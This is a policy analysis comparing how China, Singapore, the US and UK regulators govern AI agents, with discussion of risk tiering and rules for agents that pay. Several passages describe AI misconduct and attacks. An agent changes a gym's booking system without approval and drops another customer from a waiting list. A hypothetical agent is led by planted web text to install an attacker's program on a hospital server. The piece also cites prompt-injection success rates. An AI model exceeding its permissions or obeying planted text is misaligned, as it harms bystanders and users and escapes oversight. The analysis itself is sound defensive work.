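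The notice also covers upgrades that manufacturers send over the internet. According to 东方财富网, a manufacturer submits an upgrade plan and later a report, and the ministry consults experts before the upgrade formally reaches users. This lets the ministry check an agent that changes after launch. But companies often release new versions of their agents, and an expert review of each one could delay security fixes unless the ministry treats urgent ones differently.

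Under another provision, app stores are to have developers declare, with an electronic signature, whether agents may use their apps. Without the developer's consent, an agent on a phone may not access the app, even if the phone's owner allows it. A bank, for example, could keep agents out of its app.

The notice is narrower than a general law on agents because whether it applies depends on the device. It doesn't cover a company's invoice agent running on a server, for example. Binding rules with a wider scope may follow, since the State Council, China's cabinet, plans to speed up AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. 科技日报's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) describes an industry self-regulation pact on agents that 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched in November.

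### Singapore: nine risk factors for the company to weigh

Singapore's voluntary framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Version 1.5 came out on 20 May 2026 and was updated on 5 June. IMDA advises companies to first ask whether an agent suits the job, because ordinary software with fixed steps is sometimes a better choice.

IMDA treats risk as a combination of how bad the harm would be (impact) and how probable it is (likelihood). It lists the following factors, which it describes as non-exhaustive. Its examples are shortened here.

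| Factor | Affects | Higher-risk example | Lower-risk example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field and use | Impact | Carries out financial transactions | Summarises internal meetings |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Needs customers' personal data | Sees only public information |
| Access to external systems | Impact and likelihood | Browses the web or sends data to other companies | Searches a knowledge base that trusted staff maintain |
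| Scope of actions | Impact | Can change a database, or operate any program on a computer | Can only read the database, or has a few set tools |
| Reversibility | Impact | Emails people outside the company | Schedules meetings |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Chooses every step | Follows a set procedure |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Applies a nuanced policy on sharing data | Extracts action points from a transcript |
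| Outside supplier | Likelihood | Comes from a supplier that reveals little about how it works | Built and maintained by the company itself |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Several agents make decisions together | One agent works through a fixed sequence |

External access affects both the impact and the probability of a failure. An agent that can reach other companies' systems can do more damage when it fails, because it can leak data to them or overload them. An agent that reads the open web is more likely to fail, because it is more exposed to prompt injection.

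The list describes an agent's risks well, and it would cover the invoice agent that Annex III of the EU AI Act leaves out. But IMDA gives no weights, thresholds or rule for combining the factors, so two careful companies could reach different conclusions about the same agent. The factors also reflect mainly the company's view of risk. They include the number of business processes that depend on the agent, but there is no separate factor for the number of people the agent could harm or whether they can opt out, both of which the EU considers.

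### The framework's four parts

The first part of the framework covers assessing and limiting risks in advance, which includes choosing a suitable use. IMDA recommends *least privilege*, the security principle that a system gets only the access its current task needs. A person should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A company should be able to take a faulty agent offline, and should run risky tasks, such as executing code, in a closed environment.

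The second part is about keeping people accountable. A company should divide responsibility among its managers, product teams, security staff and users, and state in its contracts what outside suppliers must do. People should approve actions such as deleting data permanently or making payments. If nobody is available to approve an action, IMDA suggests that the system block it by default.

The third part covers technical controls and testing. Before launch, a company should test whether the agent completes the whole task, follows company policy and calls the right tools in the right order. It should then introduce the agent gradually and monitor it. IMDA also recommends a formal review of changes, since a small change to one agent can affect others that depend on it.

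The fourth part concerns the people who use agents. Users need to know what the agent can do, what data it can access and what they remain responsible for. Employees also need enough practice to keep their own skills, so they can judge the agent's work and take over when it fails.

IMDA gives stricter advice about a specific product, OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through chat apps and that launched with few security controls. IMDA advises against using it unmodified in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions, and against installing it on a main work computer that holds sensitive data.

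### How one company set its limits

Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells automation software, told IMDA how it put an agent in charge of its own IT help desk. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the types of request into three tiers.

About 60% of requests, including password resets and questions about the status of a job, went into the lowest tier. The agent handles these without an engineer. It proposes a solution, and the employee who asked either confirms it or objects to it. Every two weeks, a reviewer checks a sample. Another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between two programs, went into the middle tier. The agent investigates these and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it first. The remaining 10% include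 security changes and new releases of live software, and the agent does not work on them.

Like Dayos, a company can set limits by type of action, which is much more precise than rating a whole help desk low-risk or high-risk. Dayos also kept a class of work away from the agent instead of relying on human approval to make every action acceptable.

The lowest tier looks too lenient, though. Dayos considers every action in it reversible, but an agent could reset a password for an impostor, who could then read private files. An engineer can change the password again, but the impostor will still know what the files said, so the action fails Waghmare and Sufi's test for exact restoration. A check every two weeks may come far too late. The tier also includes "access requests", which could easily overlap with the "permission modifications" in the highest tier.

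Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study does not give the agent's error rate before or after the change. Dayos sells the platform the agent runs on, so it has an interest in presenting the project as a success. The case study offers a useful method for setting limits, but it is weak evidence that these limits are safe.

### The United States: standards that industry leads

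The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST writes technical standards and guidelines but cannot fine companies for ignoring them. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs the programme. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three strands of work: supporting industry-led standards, supporting open protocols that agents use to communicate, and researching security and ways to identify agents.

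NIST began the programme by asking for evidence on agent security by 9 March and for comments by 2 April on a paper about how agents should prove their identity and their authority to act. It planned to hold meetings with particular sectors from April. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says these meetings will be about barriers to AI adoption, and that research and guidelines will follow "in the months ahead".

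NIST's plans could help a bank verify which agent is calling and what its owner has authorised, so that it can refuse any other requests. NIST also plans security evaluations that would help customers compare products. But the programme as launched does not sort uses into tiers, require testing or forbid anything. A hospital would benefit from a good standard only if its supplier adopted it or the hospital made it a condition of purchase.

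### The White House accord

The White House has also obtained promises from the largest AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed. "Super intelligence" here is the president's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls, and concludes that the United States is still relying on these companies to regulate themselves.

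The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force agreed some with the signatories. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, both to monitor the safety of its models. Faisal lists SpaceX among the six companies in place of xAI, its AI business. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that reviews by company boards are also due in January. There is no penalty for missing any of these deadlines.

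These commitments mostly concern developing and controlling models. They could affect agents that the signatories run or sell, and a safer model helps everyone who builds on it. However, a hospital that uses an agent has not signed the accord. An auditor who examines a model at OpenAI will not normally know that a bank has connected it to a payment system, or that a clinic lets it change prescriptions. Existing US law still applies to the bank and the clinic, but the accord adds no duties for either.

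### Who sets the tier, and what happens on breach

The table compares the main documents. MIIT's notice has its own row because it works so differently from the Opinions.

| Document | Who decides the tier? | What follows? | What happens on breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Implementation Opinions | The CAC and sector regulators | Filing, testing and recalls in sensitive sectors; mostly self-assessment and platform rules elsewhere | No penalty of their own; other laws may apply |
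| MIIT's notice on devices | Nobody: it covers all devices of the listed kinds | Tests before licensing and a review of upgrades | The ministry can refuse a licence to a device that fails |
| Singapore's framework | The company that deploys the agent | Limits, approvals and tests that the company chooses | No penalty |
| NIST's initiative | Nobody: it has no tiers | Voluntary guidelines and standards | No penalty |
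| White House accord | Nobody: it has no tiers | Internal teams, outside audits, control standards and board reviews | No penalty |

*智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026), a short note from the University of Hong Kong, calls China's approach top-down and Singapore's bottom-up. A bottom-up approach lets Dayos rate every type of request that reaches its help desk, which no ministry could sensibly do. But a company that rates its own agent keeps the savings from a generous rating, while its customers may bear the harm. Officials may have adoption targets to meet, but they don't profit from any one agent in this way.

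The two approaches are compatible. A regulator could decide which uses need filing and testing, then require deployers to rate each of the agent's actions and explain the ratings. Singapore's list of factors would work equally well as the basis for a legal duty if it also covered people outside the company and set some minimum limits.

A penalty also has little effect if nobody outside the company learns about the breach. Under Singapore's framework, an agent's logs and the results of internal audits can stay within the company. The White House accord brings in outsiders, but the companies choose and hire them. China's lower tier depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. MIIT is in the strongest position to detect breaches, because a device must pass tests before it is licensed and the ministry can examine later upgrades. But those checks cannot cover everything an owner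 connects to the agent after buying the phone.

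## Should the rules depend on the domain, the action or the agent's autonomy?

The EU sorts agents mainly by domain, meaning the field and purpose a company uses them for, and China largely does the same. Singapore also considers what an agent can do and how independently it works. These are three ways to set an agent's tier, and the same agent can rank at the top by one and at the bottom by another. The best basis for deciding what an agent may do is the individual action, judged by how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. Regulators still need domains to set minimum standards and to settle who is in charge. Autonomy is more useful for choosing safeguards than for setting the tier.

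### Expected loss

A simple formula helps to compare the three methods:

expected daily loss = actions × error rate × share not caught × loss per error

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, and the company's checks catch nine of the ten daily errors. The remaining error might cost £200 if the agent processes orders for an online shop, or £1 million if it operates switches on a power grid. To have the same expected loss as the shop, the grid company would need 5,000 times fewer uncaught errors, or about one every 14 years.

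The company could reach that level in several ways. With the same checks, the agent would have to make no more than one error in 5 million actions. The company could instead make the agent 100 times more accurate and improve the checks so that they miss one error in 500 rather than one in ten. It could also reduce the loss from an error, for instance by limiting the agent to switches that cannot cut off many customers.

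The domain and the action mostly affect the loss per error. Autonomy mostly affects the share of errors not caught, because people have fewer chances to notice a mistake when an agent works alone. None of the three methods accounts for the number of actions. With the same error rate and checks as the shop's agent, an agent that takes 10 million actions a day and loses £5 per uncaught error would cost £5,000 a day, 25 times as much. It could still be placed in the lowest tier based on its domain and actions.

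### What the average hides

An agent that loses £200 every day has the same expected loss as one that loses £1 million once in 5,000 days. Most firms can absorb £200 a day, but a £1 million loss could bankrupt a small one. If the £1 million losses come at random, the firm has about a 93% chance of seeing none in the first year, so a clean record that year would be weak evidence that the agent is safe.

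Errors may also happen together. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that many agents run on the same few models, so one bad update could cause failures across a financial system or a power network. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have an agent that fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one hospital a day has a problem and its neighbours can help. If the agents share a fault, the average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 might fail on the same day.

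The formula can even give the wrong average if the errors that the checks miss are unusual. Suppose nine of the shop's ten daily errors cost £100 each and the tenth costs £1,100. The average is £200, but if the checks catch the nine £100 errors and miss the tenth, the shop loses £1,100 a day.

Some harms, such as a death or the exposure of someone's medical history, have no price. A regulator can assign them a monetary value for planning, but the value it chooses then largely determines the tier. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to routine losses, but the worst outcomes call for limits that a company cannot trade off against savings.

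### Tiers by domain

Tiering rules by domain allows regulators to account for the same mistake mattering more in some domains than in others, and to use what they already know about their sectors. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give examples of domain-specific concerns, including road safety for autonomous vehicles, fair treatment for customer service agents, and protection from harmful content for classroom assistants. It would be hard to cover all three in any detail with a general rule on agents.

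The main weakness of basing rules on the domain is that a domain contains many kinds of work. A hospital's agent may only book meeting rooms, while an agent in an ordinary office can empty the company's bank account. A sector's rules may also leave agents out. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), in April 2026 the US federal banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on model risk management.

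Careful rankings of domains can disagree. Stein rated tools for agents by the occupation they support, using a US database that scores how much the decisions in each job matter. A tool that marks students' work in bulk came out as low-stakes, because the rating reflects how consequential a teacher's decisions usually are. The EU AI Act, however, lists exam marking as a high-risk use, because a mark can decide someone's education or career.

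The easiest way to avoid a strict domain tier is to describe the agent differently. A company can sell a recruitment agent as an office assistant, or call work on a hospital's computers "IT maintenance". The EU's rules on intended purpose only partly prevent this.

### Tiers by action

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe five levels of what an agent can do. At the first level, the agent only works with text that someone supplies. The second level adds safe local tools, and the third adds read-only access to outside sources. At the fourth level, the agent can make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft, and at the fifth it can make payments, file final documents or change official records.

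Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. A manager's approval may make a mistaken payment less likely, but it does not make the money easier to recover. The main advantage of an action tier is that it reflects this property, so it would cover the invoice agent that a list of sensitive uses leaves out and exempt the hospital's room-booking agent.

Companies can apply the method without waiting for a regulator. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes that security teams grant agents authority for one kind of action at a time. Each workflow gets a row in a table that records, among other things, how much autonomy the agent has, who answers for it and when the permission expires. The expiry date is useful because the risk changes whenever somebody updates the model or adds a tool.

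Reversibility alone is not enough to rank actions, though. Reading a patient's records changes nothing, so it falls on the third level of Safin and Balta's scale, below saving a draft. But a privacy breach can be much worse than a bad draft. An action tier needs a separate severity score, which often depends on the domain.

An otherwise harmless action can also become harmful because of what the agent did before it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. Either step may be routine, but together they could leak customers' data. Ordinary access controls cannot distinguish such a leak from a routine email, because they check only whether the agent may send email, regardless of what it has just read.

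Computer-use agents cause a further problem because a single tool lets them do almost anything. Stein tracked 177,436 publicly available tools and estimated from downloads that the share of use involving tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General tools for operating a browser or a computer drove the increase. Downloads do not show how often agents call a tool, but the trend suggests that regulators who classify tools by name will learn less and less about what agents do with them.

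A company could game an action tier by splitting one large payment into many small ones. It could also make an irreversible action look reversible by having the agent save "drafts" that another program sends automatically after ten minutes. To prevent this, a rule would need to apply to the combined total of related actions and to the final effect of each one.

### Tiers by autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what is left for the user to do.

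| Level | The user's role | How the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked, while the user plans and decides |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck or needs consent for a consequential action |
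| 5 | Observer | Works entirely alone, while the user can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a request for research on how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user browses. At level 3, it drafts a plan, then asks the user which areas of the literature to examine more closely. At level 5, it finds the data, writes the code to analyse it and delivers a finished report. The model, the tools and the computer are the same at every level, so they treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability.

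The paper also proposes *autonomy certificates*. An outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with a particular model, set of instructions, set of tools and environment. A developer who changed any of these would have to renew the certificate. The renewal requirement addresses a weakness of one-off assessments, but agents change so often that it could create a lot of work for the testers.

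An autonomy tier gives regulators a good idea of how late a person might notice an agent's mistake, but is little help in judging how serious the mistake would be. Feng and colleagues give the example of a highly autonomous agent that runs all day without supervision but whose only tool is a calculator.

A product's level of autonomy also varies with how people use it. Anthropic found that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had completed around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. A provider that declares a level at the time of sale is therefore partly guessing how customers will use the agent.

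Autonomy is probably the easiest of the three to game, since a company can add an "approve" button and move the agent from level 5 to level 4. Feng and colleagues note that if a simple approval is all an agent needs to carry out a dangerous task, its risk is similar to that of a level 5 agent. Their definition of a "user" also includes other AI systems. A company could therefore have one agent approve another's actions and call the result level 4, with no person involved. Any law based on these levels would have to require a human approver.

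Testing would not entirely solve this. Under the paper's suggested method, evaluators let the agent try a set of tasks alone, then gradually give it more help until it succeeds. Its level depends on how much help it needed. An incompetent agent would need more help than a competent one with the same permissions, and so could receive a lower level.

There is also no common scale for autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, includes one scale on which the AI is the "consultant" at level 2, meaning that people call on it for advice, and another on which the user is the "consultant" at level 3, meaning that the agent runs the project and occasionally asks a person. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses level 4 for agents that can delegate work to others, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for agents that still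 need approval for important actions. A rule for "level 4 agents" would mean very little unless it named the scale.

### Four dimensions instead of one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Their *autonomy* scale adapts the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. *Efficacy* is how much an agent can affect its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. *Goal complexity* rises from simple aims to goals the agent must divide into many parts and balance against one another. *Generality* is the range of tasks the agent can do well. The paper rates four systems, which are now old but still illustrate the method.

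| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A rule based on autonomy alone would have put AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same tier because they have the same autonomy score, even though the worst AlphaGo could do was lose a game and Claude could operate a computer.

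The efficacy score depends on how much the agent can change, from nothing to almost everything, and on whether it acts in a simulation, through people ("mediated") or directly on the physical world. An agent with limited powers scores 1 in a simulation, 2 in a mediated setting and 3 in the physical world. Agents score 0 in all three settings if they can only observe, which again leaves out privacy.

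The grid has no proper place for an agent that makes a bank transfer. The transfer is real, so it isn't simulated. No person has to carry it out, so it isn't mediated as the paper defines the word. Nothing physical moves, so it isn't physical either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grid initial guidance and suggest that it could also include reversibility, speed and scale. These would be essential for software agents.

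The paper is most useful for assigning each dimension a different purpose. Autonomy indicates how closely people should supervise an agent, and efficacy indicates how strong the safeguards against harm should be. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the agent is doing what people want. Generality helps show whether the rules of a single domain are enough. A regulator who adds the four scores together would lose this information.

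### Proposals that combine the measures

Several proposals from 2026 combine domain, action and autonomy. In February, the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, voluntary guidance that extends NIST's general framework for managing AI risks. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the profile defines six levels of autonomy, from L0, where people have direct control, to L5, where they only observe. Agents at L4 and L5 need extra safeguards, including emergency shutdown, full activity logs and permissions tied to roles.

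Berkeley's profile also considers the action. Automated systems monitor routine steps, people review anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee handles the most critical issues. Agents that take serious, irreversible actions should have monitoring that detects failures as they happen. The profile sensibly bases an agent's general safeguards on its autonomy, and the choice of who reviews a decision on the stakes.

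According to PPC Land, the profile acknowledges that agents are classified inconsistently and that methods for measuring their risks are immature. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for managing agents' risks, but argues that its permissions suit an agent whose job stays the same. Agents instead pick tools, request access and delegate tasks as they work. The article recommends checking each action against approved limits just before the action happens. It also promotes its author's own catalogue of controls, but its criticism of fixed permissions is fair.

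*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers a more mechanical method. A company scores its agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, access to other systems, data sensitivity and how many people a failure could affect. It also assigns the agent one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. An agent that scores 3 on any dimension, or is at autonomy level 5, goes in the top tier, where the controls include third-party validation. A company therefore cannot use low scores on the other dimensions to offset an irreversible action.

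The drawback is a very crowded top tier. An agent scores 3 if it has long-term memory or connects to another company's systems, and many ordinary agents do at least one of these. The framework also calculates an average score, but this never changes the result, because the average can only reach the medium threshold of 1.5 if at least one score is 2 or more. The company also chooses the scores itself, as with Singapore's risk factors.

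*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring and adjusting an agent's tendency to act independently by examining the internal workings of its model, which would let regulators rely less on what companies report. Regulators could then set a limit for each domain and an absolute ceiling for all of them. Such measurements would be much harder to game than a questionnaire, but it is still a hypothesis that they will work. They also could not show which bank accounts a deployer has connected to the agent.

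### One agent, four tasks

Suppose a hospital group uses one general-purpose agent to compare flights, pay invoices, patch servers and direct a warehouse robot. It works at Feng and colleagues' level 4, so it asks for consent only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential. The domain column below uses an invented list of sensitive fields that includes healthcare and finance but not travel, office work, IT maintenance or warehousing.

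| Task | Tier by domain | Tier by action | Tier by autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare flights | Low | Low, because the agent only reads | Level 4 |
| Pay an invoice | Low as office work, high as finance | High, because the recipient may keep the money | Level 4 |
| Patch a hospital server | Low as IT maintenance, high as healthcare | Medium on a spare server, high on one in use | Level 4 |
| Direct a warehouse robot | Low | High near people, medium in a fenced area | Level 4 |

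Under the domain method, the invoice and the server each get two answers, depending on the label. This ambiguity is realistic. In the survey of common agents by Nannini and colleagues, server work fits best under software development, where the legal triggers are mostly transparency and product security, and patients are not mentioned. The method also does not cover the robot at all unless the list of domains includes machinery.

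Under the autonomy method, a task's level does not depend on what the task is. If the hospital let the agent compare flights without asking anyone, that harmless task would move to level 5, above the payment and the patch.

The action method gives the most sensible answers, but a list of actions would not show whether staff are using the server or whether anyone is near the robot, and two of the answers depend on those facts. TrustX ARC would put all four tasks in its top tier, because even comparing flights involves other companies' systems.

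### When one job crosses domains

One job might require all four tasks. If the hospital group tells the agent to get a faulty records server working again by Monday, the agent might compare flights for a specialist engineer, buy a spare part, have the robot fetch it from the warehouse and then patch the server.

Suppose an attacker has planted text on a travel website saying that servers of this kind need an urgent update from a certain address. The agent reads the text while comparing flights, and two hours later it installs the attacker's program on a hospital server. The attack began during the one task that both the domain method and the action method rated low-risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that general-purpose agents can carry risks from one system to another in this way.

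One option is to apply the strictest tier to the whole job. TrustX ARC has a similar rule for groups of agents, in which every agent inherits the highest tier of any member. The rule is simple, and a company cannot escape it by dividing the work among several agents. It would also bring the travel website under the hospital's strictest controls, but the agent might then need approval to look up a flight. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers who lose interest may start approving requests without thinking, and a stream of trivial requests would encourage that. The rule could also push staff towards unofficial tools for simple tasks.

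A separate tier for each action avoids that burden. The agent could look up flights freely and pay small invoices within a limit, but would need consent for any action on the server. However, the engineer who gives consent may see only a plausible request to install an urgent update, with nothing to show that the idea came from a travel website.

The third answer is to change the agent's permissions as it moves between domains. Kaptein and colleagues describe a checker that sits outside the agent and examines every proposed step. It estimates the probability that the step would break a rule, based on the agent's identity, its actions so far, the step itself and what is happening elsewhere in the organisation. In the hospital's case, such a checker could remove access to the server as soon as the agent opened an outside website. The agent would regain access only in a new session that contained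 none of the website's text.

This is the only one of the three that deals directly with the attack, but it is also the least proven. The paper by Kaptein and colleagues is conceptual, with no experimental results, and it lists estimating risk as an open problem. The checker also has to detect when the agent has entered a new domain. It cannot rely on the agent's report, because planted text could have misled the agent. It would have to identify the domain from the account, server or machine that the agent is trying to reach.

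Complete separation would make some jobs impossible, since the hospital needs to know when the engineer will land before it shuts down the server. The system could pass on only the date and hour of arrival from the web page. That works for simple facts but not for a long technical manual that the agent must read before it installs the patch.

Changing permissions would not settle which regulator is responsible either. If the patch failed, the hospital might have to deal with health, data protection and cybersecurity authorities, whatever the checker had allowed.

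The most workable approach is probably to assign each action a tier, take minimum standards from the domain whose systems the action affects, and make permissions depend on what the agent has already read and done. If a company cannot show that it keeps the steps of a job separate, the strictest tier should apply to the whole job. This would give companies a reason to separate the steps, and those that didn't could still use agents under the stricter rules.

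## What rules suit agents that shop, pay and manage money on the web?

The most useful rule for an agent that spends someone's money is a spending limit that a bank or card network enforces. The agent then cannot exceed the limit, whatever it reads or misunderstands. Shops and banks also need a reliable way to check whom an agent acts for. Payment and consumer law already covers much of what can go wrong, but parts of it assume that the buyer is a person who sees the price before paying.

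### One purchase, from instruction to refund

The law firm Freshfields (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a holiday to Argentina below a set price and pay with the card that earns the most rewards. Suppose the user lives in London and sets a limit of £2,000.

The first difficulty is consent. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 require a customer's explicit consent to a payment, and Payment Expert (2026), a trade news site, notes that this suits humans who make deliberate decisions. When an agent books a trip, the user has agreed to a destination and a budget but has not seen the airline, the hotel or the final price. The rules on standing authorities, such as direct debits, only partly fit, because a direct debit goes to a company the customer has already chosen.

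The airline also needs to know who its customer is. It may not notice that software is making the booking, because the agent enters the right password through what looks like an ordinary browser. The agent can also tick the box confirming that the passenger has read the baggage rules when the passenger has not.

Before the payment goes through, the bank usually has to apply *strong customer authentication*, a check of two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. An agent that can read the user's messages can copy the code. The bank then knows that someone or something has access to the phone, but not that a person agreed to this payment. A fingerprint would be better proof, although the agent would have to wait for its user. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, expects new rules on consent and authorisation for agents' transactions.

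Fraud checks have a similar weakness. Banks look for signs such as an unfamiliar device, unusual speed or a purchase at 3 a.m., and a legitimate agent may show all of them. If banks relax these checks for agents, a thief who has hijacked an agent also becomes harder to catch.

A UK bank must normally refund a payment that the user did not authorise. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard identifies the distinction between authorised and unauthorised payments as important for agents. If the agent books the wrong month but stays within the £2,000, the bank could reasonably say that the user authorised the payment. UK law lets people cancel most online purchases within 14 days, but this right does not cover flights or hotel stays on fixed dates. The user would have to rely on the airline's and hotel's own terms, or try to make the agent's provider pay.

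### What happens when agents trade

In Project Vend, Anthropic had its model Claude run an office shop in 2025. The project is still one of the few public records of an agent handling real sales over several weeks. The agent sold metal cubes at a loss and, for a time, told customers to send money to a payment account that did not exist. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers.

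In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools. Requiring the agent to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them helped a lot. Appointing a second agent as its manager worked less well, because the manager approved most requests for lenient treatment. The trial was small and its customers enjoyed tricking the agent, so it is a poor guide to how often agents fail. But it does suggest that a fixed procedure is a better safeguard than supervision by a similar model.

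An agent can harm people who have no part in a purchase. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a cyber intelligence agency, described one such incident in August 2026 after a report by ABC News. According to ASD (2026), an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this.

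ASD calls this *specification gaming*, in which an agent achieves the literal goal through a shortcut its user did not want. It advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review and approve their actions. It also tells owners of online services to scan their software for weaknesses and authenticate users properly. This advice is sensible because the gym's system evidently let a customer's agent do things the gym did not permit. A spending limit would not have helped, because the harm did not involve a payment.

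Prompt injection is a more direct threat to a user's money. In August 2025, Anthropic tested its browser agent on 123 cases of planted text. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time, and 11.2% after the company added defences. In November, it reported that attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against a newer model, in a different test with a stronger attacker. These are Anthropic's own figures for models it has since replaced, and they cover only pages that contain an attack, which most pages do not.

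Even a 1% attack success rate is high for an agent with access to a bank account. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Ordinary mistakes add to the risk, since Li and colleagues found that agents also act unsafely when nobody is attacking them.

### What the UK's financial regulator expects

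The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms in the UK. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, is for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents in financial services. It followed a joint statement on personal agents by the FCA and other UK regulators.

In *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, Albu (2026) reports that the FCA is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Whether a company needs authorisation depends on what its agent does, and calling itself a technology provider doesn't exempt it. The table gives examples of the activities Albu lists. Its first row follows Addleshaw Goddard's view of payment systems.

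| What the agent does | Might its provider need authorisation? |
|---|---|
| Passes saved card details to a shop | Perhaps not, though data protection law may apply |
| Starts payments for the user, or holds money in a built-in wallet | Yes, for payment services |
| Collects balances from the user's accounts at several banks | Yes, for information services |
| Finds a lender and arranges a loan | Yes, for credit broking |
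| Tells the user which pension to choose | Yes, for financial advice |
| Promotes an investment | Yes, for financial promotions |

A general-purpose agent could do all of these in one afternoon. The FCA recognises that some products will need authorisation at launch and that others may need it later as they change. It plans to keep assessing these services, which is important because a provider can turn an agent that explains pensions into one that recommends them with a small change to its instructions. The FCA also expects providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of a model's financial information and to back them with safeguards. The safeguards matter for agents that move money, because a disclaimer alone would do little for the user after a transfer.

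FCA-regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for an agent even if the firm buys it from another company. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls can manage those risks, both in real time and under stress. For example, a bank whose agents move customers' savings to the best available account might run a stress test in which a false rumour prompts thousands of agents to withdraw money from the same bank at once. The FCA's Consumer Duty also applies, so firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives.

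Other firms will meet agents as customers. Before a firm accepts an agent's payment, the FCA expects it to work out:

- how it can tell that it is dealing with an agent
- what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do
- how the customer can get help if something goes wrong
- whether it should accept payments that an agent instructs, or that come from a digital wallet under an agent's control
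- what liabilities it would take on by accepting them.

These are the right questions, but the FCA mostly leaves firms to answer them. It has since planned a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's October report, *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). On 30 November, it called for clear limits on agents and described good and poor practice, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026). The FCA is also considering with the Treasury whether payment rules need to change, according to The Payments Association's *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*.

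UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade association, wants more clarity but has asked the regulator not to hurry, arguing that premature rules could slow useful products. That is a fair argument against prescribing a particular technology while several are still competing, but a weaker one against rules on consent and refunds. More pilots will not settle whether a customer "authorised" an agent's mistake, and until a court or Parliament does, customers of different banks may get different answers.

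### Consumer law and the seller's agent

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law, published a research paper on agents and consumers on 9 March 2026, along with guidance for businesses. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) summarises both.

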